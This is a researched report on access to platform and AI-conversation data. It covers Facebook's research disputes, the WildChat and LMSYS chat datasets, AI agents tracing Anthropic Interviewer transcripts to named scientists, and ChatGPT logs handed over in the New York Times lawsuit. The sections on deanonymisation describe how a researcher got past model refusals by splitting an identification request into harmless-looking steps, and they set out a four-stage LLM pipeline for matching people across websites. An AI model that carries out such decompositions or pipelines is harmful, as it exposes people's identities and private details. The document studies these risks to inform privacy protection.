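Researchers still learned a good deal about popular sites. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed 1,231 widely read news domains from 2017 to 2020. They found two periods, around major changes to Facebook's ranking of posts, when the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened and the quality of the news they read fell. They could not show that the ranking changes were the cause. They studied only the most-viewed domains, partly because noise would have made the figures for smaller ones unreliable.

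### The missing American users

In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the figures in the dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match its public report on its most-viewed content. Facebook had left out Americans whose political leaning it could not estimate. They made up about half of its US users, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021), and accounted for more than half of engagement, according to Fraxanet and colleagues. The remaining users were those who engaged with political pages, so the error biased the kind of research the dataset was meant to support.

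Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes King as saying that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Persily called it "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community". Facebook apologised and reportedly corrected the data.

There is no evidence that Facebook left these users out on purpose, and the noise did not cause the error. But researchers could not inspect the records behind the counts, and the error lasted about 19 months. Giglietto caught it only because he could compare the dataset with other figures Facebook had published. Outsiders with only one source from a company may never find such a mistake.

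### Whether the scandal justified closing access

Facebook had some good reasons to tighten access. Kogan held a real university post, so checking his credentials would not have exposed him. Deletion could not be verified, and the myPersonality leak happened even though the lecturer apparently meant no harm. These facts justify refusing to hand out copies of identifiable data. Facebook had also just agreed to pay $5 billion, which gave it reason to be cautious, as King and Persily acknowledged while disputing its reading of the law.

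But Kogan collected the data through Facebook's ordinary channel for app developers, not through a research programme. The ICO's letter records that he had first asked Facebook, on 6 May 2014, to extend his access for research, and Facebook had refused. Facebook left the developer channel open to him for another year. By May 2015, almost three years before the scandal, it had fixed the main flaw, access to friends' data. Ingram notes that Facebook's later restrictions on apps and other outside software also affected researchers, including those at New York University (NYU).

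The scandal therefore supports keeping data in an enclave and limiting what apps can collect. It gives little reason to stop academics from studying public posts or data that people knowingly donate.

### Whether Facebook used privacy to avoid scrutiny

The clearest evidence that Facebook misused privacy as a justification comes from its dispute with NYU. Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it did so to stop unauthorised data collection and protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order" (Fortune, 2021).

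Samuel Levine, the FTC's acting consumer protection chief, publicly rejected this explanation. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, he called the claim that the order had required the suspensions "inaccurate". The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, according to a passage quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021). By the time Levine wrote, Facebook had changed its argument. A spokesman said that the order required Facebook to have privacy rules and that the researchers had broken them, according to *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*.

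Facebook also said the extension gathered usernames and links to profiles, some of which were not public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021). The suspensions did not stop the collection that Facebook objected to, as Fortune reports that the researchers said their extension was still sending them data. The researchers did lose access to Facebook's own archive of political ads, but that did not protect the privacy of the extension's users.

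The evidence from URL Shares is less clear. The blog Political Data Science (2020) argued that Facebook was using privacy as an excuse to withhold data. It pointed out that CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, gave exact counts of reactions to public posts and could be used to find the names of people who had reacted. It argued that adding noise to the same kind of count in URL Shares protected nobody.

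That complaint is fair for reactions to public posts, but views and clicks are private. A count for women over 65 in a small country might reflect one person's click on an article about divorce, and a relative might guess who she was. King and Persily also say that no internet company had previously given academics data on which links people saw. Facebook's decision to release that data suggests it wasn't only trying to avoid scrutiny.

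CrowdTangle covered public posts, so privacy is a poor explanation for why Meta closed it. Facebook had bought the tool in 2016 and let academics and journalists use it. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* used its data to post daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook. Right-wing commentators often dominated the lists. In 2021, Roose reported that executives were arguing over how much the company should reveal. Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. It said CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, was better.

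The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram and, unlike CrowdTangle, shows how many times people viewed them. But researchers must apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan, and approved researchers who use the Library's programming interface work inside an enclave. One privacy benefit of an enclave for public posts is that Meta can remove a post from the Library after someone deletes it, which it could not do with a copy on a researcher's laptop.

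For-profit news organisations, many of which had used CrowdTangle, cannot apply to the Library. Privacy does not explain this rule, because the enclave would restrict a reporter as much as a professor. Meta now has less freedom to set such conditions in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data.

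## Published AI conversations: WildChat and Anthropic Interviewer

Academics have collected and published real AI conversations without relying on AI companies to share them. In 2023 two groups put free chatbots online, recorded what people typed, and later published the conversations in datasets called WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both groups removed names and other obvious identifiers before publication. In December 2025 Anthropic published a smaller set of 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted with people about their work. Outside researchers have since traced some of the WildChat conversations and Anthropic interviews to their sources. They used AI agents to trace the interviews, at a cost of a few dollars or less per person.

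### Free chatbots in exchange for data

WildChat is a collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to how the researchers would collect, use and share their conversations. The main release has one million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle, hosts a later version that runs to July 2025.

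The WildChat team searched the text for personal details using Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, and their own rules, and removed what they found. They replaced each user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. The published records contain this hash, the time of the conversation, and the user's country and state.

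The code lets researchers follow a user over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses it with the location to link conversations in the later version, and after some filtering counts 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million codes. The links are unreliable because a whole household can share one address and a person's address can change from week to week. When a link is correct, it helps an attacker as AOL's ID numbers did. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public website that would let an attacker search both datasets without downloading them, and one of its demonstrated uses is studying a particular user's conversations.

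LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, collected its million conversations between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses and involved 25 models. LMSYS relied on its website's terms of use for consent. It tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, and a partner's software replaced people's names with labels. In LMSYS's example, a student called Mary asks for a short biography and mentions that she is a beginner freelancer who has worked with James. The published version replaces their names with NAME_1 and NAME_2 but keeps the details that she is a student and a beginner freelancer. LMSYS also offered the raw conversations to people who filled in a form about how they planned to use them.

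Both datasets are still useful. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) used 1.7 million requests from them to test whether services that send each request to either a cheap or an expensive model leak what people asked about through a log of those choices, without the text. One service sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the expensive model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length, so the log does reveal something. Chen could run this test without asking any AI company for its logs.

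### What redaction left in WildChat

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, at most one per IP address. They ran a commercial Microsoft detector on text that Presidio had already screened for personal information. The detector still flagged personal information in more than 70% of the queries. The rate was 48% for translation requests and 16% for code-editing requests. Presidio is rule-based and often missed details typed in an unusual format.

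The 70% figure overstates the danger. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many of the people may be fictional, because WildChat's users often asked for stories. The detector also mislabelled every string it identified as an international bank account number. Most of these were access tokens for services such as Telegram, and a stranger could have used them immediately. Email and street addresses were rare, but when the team read them, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. The data also contained a real passport number.

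A conversation can be embarrassing even if it contains no identifiers, so the team also had GPT-4 sort the conversations by topic. Almost 15% mentioned something sensitive that identifier detectors do not look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Hobbies and habits came up in 8.7% of conversations, health in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. The team checked 20 conversations per topic by hand and found GPT-4's labels 87% accurate on average.

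These rates count topics, whether or not the user revealed anything private. The paper's example for health is a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. Counting topics is probably one reason the paper's rate is so much higher than the one in 300 that Mollaeefar and colleagues found in shared chats, where they counted only disclosures. WildChat's users may also have been unusual. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some used it to avoid being banned by OpenAI, which would fill the dataset with erotic stories and attempts to defeat safeguards. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT use as a whole.

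### Conversations traced to two newsrooms

In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) traced WildChat conversations to the newsrooms they came from without any advanced technology. They started with conversations in which software had found at least four types of personal information. In these, they noticed people writing news articles for two outlets, one in southern California and one in a small Mediterranean country. They searched all 650,000 conversations then in the dataset for place names in those areas. They then looked on the outlets' websites for articles that resembled the chatbot's answers, and matched 78 conversations to 111 published articles.

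The method worked because the journalists had published what the chatbot wrote. In the median case, about 62% of the chatbot's draft reappeared in the article in the same order. Most of the Californian articles came out the day after the conversation and most of the Mediterranean ones the same day, so the timestamps in the dataset helped confirm a match. Anyone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a web page, a job advertisement or a product review creates the same kind of link, and removing names does not break it.

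The journalists had also pasted in material from people who had not consented. One conversation contained a complete WhatsApp exchange with a source, including the source's phone number and details about their children's health.

Brigham and colleagues reported these conversations to the WildChat team, which removed them from the public version. Mireshghallah and colleagues also reported the sensitive examples they found but do not mention any removal. In either case, the team could change only its own copy. UMass' *Wildchat*, an entry in a university computing cluster's catalogue, lists a copy that the cluster's staff downloaded in July 2024 from a third party's upload. Nothing suggests that this copy contains the removed conversations, but the WildChat team cannot edit it. Brigham and colleagues did not name the outlets but posted the conversations' ID numbers, so someone with an older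 copy could presumably look up exactly what the team removed.

### What a licence can do after a download

Of the two licences, LMSYS's is much stricter. Users must not try to identify anyone or infer sensitive personal data, and they must not share the dataset. If LMSYS asks, they must delete their copies and confirm the deletion in writing. To get the file, a person enters a name, email address, affiliation and country, and clicks to accept.

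AI2 releases the later version of WildChat under a standard open licence, ODC-By, which has no such rules. When AI2 moved another dataset to the same licence, it explained that anyone could copy, change and redistribute the data as long as they credited the source. AI2's own, more restrictive *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) bars uses such as military surveillance and requires recipients to impose the same limits on anyone they share the data with. It would not have protected WildChat's users either, because it does not forbid identifying people.

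LMSYS would probably struggle to enforce its ban on identifying users. Someone working on a private computer can identify a user without leaving a trace, and LMSYS would find out only if that person said so. People can also put a false name on the form. Someone who gets the file from a friend never accepted the licence, so LMSYS could act only against the friend, and only if it knew who the friend was. Even Facebook could not confirm that Kogan and SCL had deleted its data.

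The ban probably discourages staff at universities and companies from looking up people they know, because their employers have reputations to protect and lawyers who read licences. But it also restricts the privacy researchers who would be the first to discover that a file is unsafe. Read literally, LMSYS's terms forbid the kind of test that Brigham and colleagues ran on WildChat, while a determined attacker can ignore them. A licence could permit such tests if an ethics board approves them and the researchers report privately to the publisher.

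Some newer datasets try to deal with withdrawals. *sharetrawl*, which had 244,484 conversations by September 2026, collects them from links that people have shared publicly on nine platforms. Its terms forbid redistribution and require users of the dataset to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed. This improves on WildChat's arrangement if the notices reach everyone who has a copy and everyone complies.

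### Why Anthropic's interviews are a fair test

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people and helps analyse their answers. Anthropic recruited 1,250 professionals through crowdwork platforms to try it. A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 were in creative jobs and 125 were scientists. Each talked with the tool for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI at work. Anthropic published all the transcripts with the participants' consent, after removing some details.

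The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts come from a study rather than from deployment, and participants knew that strangers would read their answers. The interviews are still a fair test of whether redaction protects conversational text. As in ordinary chats, people typed freely to an AI and revealed details gradually. The publisher then deleted identifying parts and released the rest, as a company sharing de-identified transcripts would.

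The differences between these interviews and normal chats both raise and lower the risk of identification. Participants who expect an audience should be more careful than someone who thinks a chat is private. But the tool asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, which invites more identifying detail than most chats contain. Scientists also publish their work, so an attacker can compare it with the description, whereas a nurse who asks a chatbot to reword a complaint leaves fewer public traces. For scientists, though, interviews differ little from normal chats, since OpenAI's own study found that they discuss research ideas with ChatGPT in detail.

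### Six interviews matched to published work

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, had her first results within a day of the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes the attack only in outline, to avoid helping others repeat it. Li had an AI model read the 125 interviews with scientists and pick out the 24 that it judged to discuss a specific published work, such as a paper or a dissertation. For each of these, an AI agent searched the web for publications that fitted the description, rated its confidence in each candidate, and gave reasons for and against the match.

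Seven interviews produced a match with the highest confidence rating. Li read each transcript alongside the matched publication, compared their methods, findings, timing and team make-up, and accepted six of the matches. In the seventh case, the project still seemed to be under review at a journal, and the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group. Li did not count this match, but expects the interviewee to become easier to identify once the paper is published.

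Matching an interview to a publication does not always identify the interviewee, because a publication can have several authors. Some of the six matched publications were dissertations, which have a single author. For a paper with five authors, remarks in the interview about supervising a student or writing the code may narrow down the candidates. Li does not say how many of the six interviews led to exactly one person, and her judgement that the matches were right is based on her own reading.

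Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li also tried the attack without writing code, by typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search, and reports similar success.

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests to identify anonymous people. Li got around these refusals by splitting the task into steps that are harmless on their own. Asking a model to find the paper that matches a project description is an ordinary literature search, which thousands of students do every day. Someone who wants to read the paper and someone who wants to expose its author can make the same request, so a rule strict enough to stop Li would also block the students' searches.

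### Anthropic's reply

On 5 December, Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to explain the risk to the participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic answered that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. By 8 January 2026 it had done nothing more. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, an Anthropic spokesperson repeated that participants knew their answers would be public, and added that the company follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

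This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but a weaker one to the charge that participants misunderstood the risk. The script for the general workforce interviews included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which many would take as a promise of anonymity. The advice to leave out identifying details also works only if people can recognise them. A scientist who describes a project and answers the tool's follow-up questions can hardly avoid giving the details that Li's agent used.

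Exposure could hurt some participants. According to Li, some doubted their own technical skills, described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid, or criticised collaborators, who had given no consent.

A company that released ordinary users' chats could not use Anthropic's defence, because those users have not agreed to publication. Its redaction would have to protect them.

### Matching people across websites

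A month after Li's paper, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the attack on the interviews with their own agent. Most of the team work at ETH Zurich, and one, Nicholas Carlini, works at Anthropic. They chose 33 interviews in which scientists talked about their past research. The agent named a person in 11 of them and refused or made no guess in the other 22. When the team checked the 11 names, nine looked right and two didn't fit the transcript in some way.

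Reports have given this result both as 9 of 33 and as 9 of 125. The team attacked 33 interviews, so the agent succeeded in 27% of its attempts. The dataset has 125 scientists in total, and nine is 7% of them. Neither figure measures the share of scientists who could be identified. The 7% figure may be too low because the team did not attack the other 92 interviews, and the 27% figure is probably too high because the team picked the 33 interviews for their discussion of past research. Both figures also rely on nine names that no one could confirm.

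For that reason the team also ran tests where they knew the right answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and deleted names, links and usernames, and an agent then tried to find the person on the web. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so it was right 90% of the time when it gave a name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

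A larger test went the other way. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, the team looked for the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method has four stages:

1. Extract. A language model reads everything a person has posted and condenses it into a short profile, with details such as job, city and interests.
2. Search. Software compares the profiles and produces a shortlist of the most similar ones.
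3. Reason. Language models read the shortlist, pick the likeliest match or none, and check it.
4. Calibrate. The attacker decides how confident a match must be before accepting it. A stricter setting finds fewer people but makes fewer mistakes.

The extraction stage lets an attacker start from ordinary writing, where the Netflix attack needed a neat table of ratings.

The team looked for 987 people and matched about 445 of them correctly, with four or five wrong matches. That is a recall (the share of the people sought who were found) of 45.1% at a precision (the share of guesses that were right) of 99%. A version of the Netflix method, adapted to jobs, cities and programming languages, found 0.1% at the same precision, or about one person. Without the reasoning stage, the team's recall fell to 4.4%.

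People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit film forums, researchers split each user's posts into two accounts and tried to rejoin them using only the films the user discussed. At 90% precision, they rejoined 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. A company that releases one conversation per user should therefore expose people far less than one that releases a year of each user's conversations.

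### How far the forum results apply to chat users

Recall would probably be lower than these figures for people who want to stay anonymous. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a Hacker News page is not trying to be anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The models' training data may also have included Hacker News posts.

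The tests with LinkedIn profiles had another advantage over a real attack, because everyone the team looked for was in the pool of candidates. A real attacker with a file of chats would not know which users had a findable public profile. The paper gives a formula for how this affects precision:

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, TPR is the share the attacker matches correctly, and FMR is the share the attacker matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names someone.

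Suppose the attacker correctly matches 50% of the people who are in the pool, wrongly matches 1% of them, and also names someone for 1% of the people who are not in it. If everyone is in the pool, 98% of the guesses are right, but if only one target in a hundred is, just 33% are right. Most of the people named would then have had no part in the conversation, and some might face accusations over it.

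An attacker can compensate by guessing only when very confident. From separate tests on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, this approach would still find about 9% of the users who had one, with 90% of its guesses correct. Their experiment was too small to establish this, because that level of precision allows only about one false guess for every million people with no match, and the team tested 5,000 such people.

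People have also been harder to identify from some kinds of text than from the interviews. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier test on anonymised court decisions, in which even the best language models struggled to name the people involved.

Agents can identify people from location data as well as text. In a feasibility study from June 2026, researchers gave agents simulated location points at and around people's real home and work addresses. The agents searched public records and social media, and correctly named the person in 18 of 43 cases. All 18 were among the 25 people whom the study classed as re-identifiable. WildChat gives only a country and state, which is far too coarse for this attack, but an agent log that records a user's map searches or deliveries could be precise enough.

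### The price of an attempt

Most people in these datasets remain unidentified, as far as anyone knows. Li matched six of 125 scientists to their work, and nobody has published a comparable attempt on the other 1,125 interviews or on the whole of WildChat. Most of these people used to be protected because few attackers would spend hours of skilled work identifying a stranger, but Li's agent did that work in four minutes.

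At Li's price, trying every conversation in a file of one million would cost up to $500,000. That would deter most attackers, but a cheap first pass could discard the conversations with nothing to search for, as Li's first pass did with 101 of the 125 interviews. Someone looking for one particular person would pay far less.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that publishers run such an agent on a file before releasing it, to see whom it identifies. AI companies are well placed to do this because they often know who their users are and could check the agent's guesses against their account records, which outside researchers cannot do. But as with the Netflix file, later methods may identify people whom today's methods miss, and both attacks on the interviews used models that are now about a year old.

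## ChatGPT logs handed over in the New York Times lawsuit

OpenAI handed over ChatGPT conversations under court order, whereas AOL and the WildChat team chose to publish their records. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million conversations to The New York Times and other publishers suing the company. A second order in March added 88 million. This is the largest known disclosure of AI conversations to outsiders. The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object.

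The Times sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats them to users. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Before a US trial, each side has to give the other relevant evidence, a stage called discovery. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted logs that would show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the discovery disputes, and District Judge Sidney Stein can set aside her orders only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

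### From 1.4 billion logs to 20 million

The dates below come from both sides' court filings, except for the date of the March 2026 order, which comes from Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–August 2025 | The publishers propose a sample of 1.4 billion logs, then ask for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and accept 20 million |
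| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details |
| Early December 2025 | Wang refuses to reconsider, and orders OpenAI to give the same logs to a group of authors who are also suing |
| 15 December 2025 | OpenAI hands over a heavily redacted version |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds Wang's orders |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI hands over a version with fewer redactions |
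| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million logs |
| 9 July 2026 | The publishers ask the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery |

The publishers wanted a large sample because the conversations they were looking for are rare. In the objection it filed with Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations bear directly on their articles. In a sample of 20 million, that is between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

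Both sides' arguments over sampling drew on a similar case against Anthropic, in which the court had used Cochran's formula to decide how many records a sample needs:

n = z² · p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of records, p is the share of records expected to have the feature, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If p is 0.001%, a random sample of 20 million gives about 200 relevant conversations, with a margin of error of about 14%. The publishers' original request for 120 million would have reduced the margin to about 6%, making the estimate a little more than twice as precise but exposing six times as many conversations.

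### Whether OpenAI should have searched the logs itself

The two sides had agreed on which 20 million conversations to sample, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised to hand over all of them. In her *Order* of 7 November, Wang treated that question as irrelevant because she thought it was appropriate for OpenAI to hand over the full sample either way.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample for agreed keywords and for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles, and to hand over only the relevant conversations. For the rest, the publishers would get only labels from software that sorts chats by type of use. The publishers estimated that their experts would have read at most about 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

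Wang held that the other conversations were relevant too. OpenAI's fair-use defence relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT unrelated to news, so a chat about a holiday or a tax return is evidence for that defence. The publishers could hardly test that evidence if they saw only labels assigned by OpenAI's software. The publishers had also worried that agreeing on search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI replied that both sides had already used such searches elsewhere in the case without raising this concern.

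Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied Wang on privacy: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order would limit what the recipients could do with it.

OpenAI's best reply concerned the second safeguard, de-identification. In two sworn statements, its witnesses explained that the company's process was not designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone, such as confidential source code, a trading strategy or a medical history. Its lawyers also cited the AOL user whom two Times reporters had identified. They noted that the Times had so far kept its own staff's AI chats out of the case, partly by claiming a reporter's right to protect confidential material.

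OpenAI was right that names are only part of the problem, since AI agents have traced interviews to published papers. But a lawyer or expert who has signed a court undertaking has much less reason to identify a stranger than someone who downloads a public file. The court judged the three safeguards together, so de-identification did not have to withstand every attacker on the internet.

OpenAI also relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court stopped regulators from obtaining thousands of wiretapped calls before the relevant ones had been identified. That court said a protective order was not enough, because it would not prevent the initial disclosure. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had recorded, since users gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them as part of its normal business. He also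 found no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

Stein's reasoning leaves users with little protection in future cases, because nearly all chatbot use is voluntary in this sense. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had warned that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations, whereas courts do not let people suing Google search millions of Gmail accounts. This warning is somewhat overstated, because other courts don't have to follow Stein, and a plaintiff whose claim doesn't concern a chatbot's output would find it harder to show that the logs are relevant.

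### What the protective order allows

A protective order is a court order that restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it. In this case the restrictions depend on how OpenAI labels the material. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) limits material marked for attorneys' eyes only to the publishers' outside lawyers and their staff, experts who sign an undertaking, the court, and contractors such as court reporters. Each publisher may also name up to five of its own lawyers who have no role in business or editorial decisions. Reporters and editors may not see the material. OpenAI presumably gave the chat logs this label.

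The authors suing OpenAI have a similar order, the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Wang signed in March 2025. Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit. If it reaches an unauthorised person, they must tell OpenAI at once and try to get it back. They must also report any data breach involving personal information. If another court demands the material, they must warn OpenAI so that it can object. Within 60 days of the end of the case, including appeals, they must return or destroy everything and confirm this in writing, though lawyers may keep filings and expert reports that contain some of the material. Anyone who deliberately breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court.

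These terms resemble the LMSYS licence in some ways but are much easier to enforce, because the recipients are named people whom a judge can punish directly, and many are lawyers who could lose their careers over a breach. However, their promise to delete the logs is as hard to check as the one Kogan gave Facebook.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. The publishers' experts can search the logs but can't take the file away. OpenAI had earlier set up a "sandbox" for its training data, a room in San Francisco where the publishers' side worked on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one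 machine. OpenAI answered that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost.

The authors' order protects OpenAI better than it protects the users. Before an expert sees the most sensitive material, the authors' lawyers must check whether the expert has worked for a company that develops AI models, but no one has to check whether the expert competes with the users who wrote the chats. The order also sets rules for OpenAI's source code that don't apply to conversations. The code must be on a computer with no network connection, in a room without phones, and each side can show it to no more than three outside experts.

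Some conversations could also become public through the court. Lawyers can ask a judge to seal a filing that quotes a chat, but under the authors' order there is no presumption that the judge will agree. A separate agreement or order will govern the use of the material at trial.

No leak from the logs appears to have been reported. OpenAI would have good reason to publicise one, and its timeline of the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists none. This is weak evidence that there has been no large leak. An expert could still have recognised someone and kept quiet, and users can't look for signs of harm because they don't know whether their conversations are in the sample.

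### Nineteen billion redactions

In their July 2026 motion, the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say the version OpenAI delivered on 15 December contained over 19 billion redactions. That is about 950 per conversation if the version included all 20 million conversations. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang used a figure of 15.4 million logs, which would raise the average to more than 1,200.

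OpenAI redacted the logs with an AI tool, added extra layers of its own, and called the result "intentionally robust". It may have added the layers to remove private details, since it had told Stein five days before the delivery that ordinary de-identification leaves such details in place. But according to the transcript that the publishers quote, Wang said at a hearing that OpenAI had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". She has not ruled on whether OpenAI acted improperly.

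OpenAI delivered a new version a week later. The publishers say it still hides many of their own names and web addresses, which makes it harder to find conversations that involve their articles. Tools that remove names tend to do this because they can't separate the names a reader is looking for, such as "The Daily News" or a reporter's byline, from the rest. OpenAI could have exempted a list of publishers' names and web addresses with little loss of privacy for users. Researchers who study de-identified logs will need similar exceptions for whatever they study, such as drug names or politicians' names.

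The publishers also complain that the sample is no longer representative. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals after the two sides agreed on the list. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. If users tend to delete their most sensitive chats, or those where they tried to get around a newspaper's paywall, the remaining sample will understate how common such chats are. The publishers' filings contain no direct evidence of which chats users deleted.

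### The 78 million conversations OpenAI already had

While the two sides argued over the sample, OpenAI had another collection of about 78 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers allege that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified it by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and block the copying of protected text. They say they learned the full details only in April 2026, when OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco testified a second time. A second collection held 10 million conversations, and together the two match the 88 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March.

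The publishers' main accusation is that OpenAI misled the court. In May 2025, Monaco stated under oath that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. The publishers say OpenAI had already built and used such tools. If that's true, they gave up their request for 120 million logs because of a technical obstacle that didn't exist. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders can't check how much the two statements conflict.

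OpenAI disputes this. It told the court in February 2026 that the older collections were unrepresentative and "useless to this case", and that it would have to de-identify data before giving it to anyone outside the company. This may be a fair distinction, since data given to a company's opponents may need more thorough de-identification than data used by its own engineers. The older collections also can't replace the sample of 20 million conversations, because they contain none in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web before answering.

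In May 2026 OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on the machine where the publishers' team inspected training data. If OpenAI is right about the date, the publishers' experts had access to all 78 million for months while its lawyers were arguing that handing over 20 million would violate users' privacy. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either hid the collection on that machine or had not realised it was there, and an access system can't protect records that the company has lost track of.

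The July motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million logs as evidence, to treat it as established that the logs show substantial copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay the publishers' costs. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the accusations plainly false and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed its opposition on 14 August, arguing that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were attacking routine discovery practices. Microsoft, also a defendant, opposed the motion too. The court does not appear to have ruled on it, as OpenAI's timeline lists no decision by the end of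 October, although the company chooses what to include.

### Why refusing researchers does not keep logs private

OpenAI's rules on voluntary research access did not affect the disclosure of its logs in the lawsuit. A company that has never given academics access to its logs can still be required to open them to an opponent's experts, who may themselves be academics. In the case against Anthropic, music publishers obtained a sample of 5 million records, though OpenAI points out that Anthropic had offered it.

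A court can also make a company keep conversations that it would otherwise delete. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve all such log data from then on, including chats that users had chosen to delete, so for several months users could not know whether a deleted chat was gone. OpenAI fought the order, and in October 2025 the two sides agreed to relax it, but OpenAI still had to keep logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had listed. The publishers allege that OpenAI never fully complied, which Wang called "an ongoing issue" at a hearing in February 2026.

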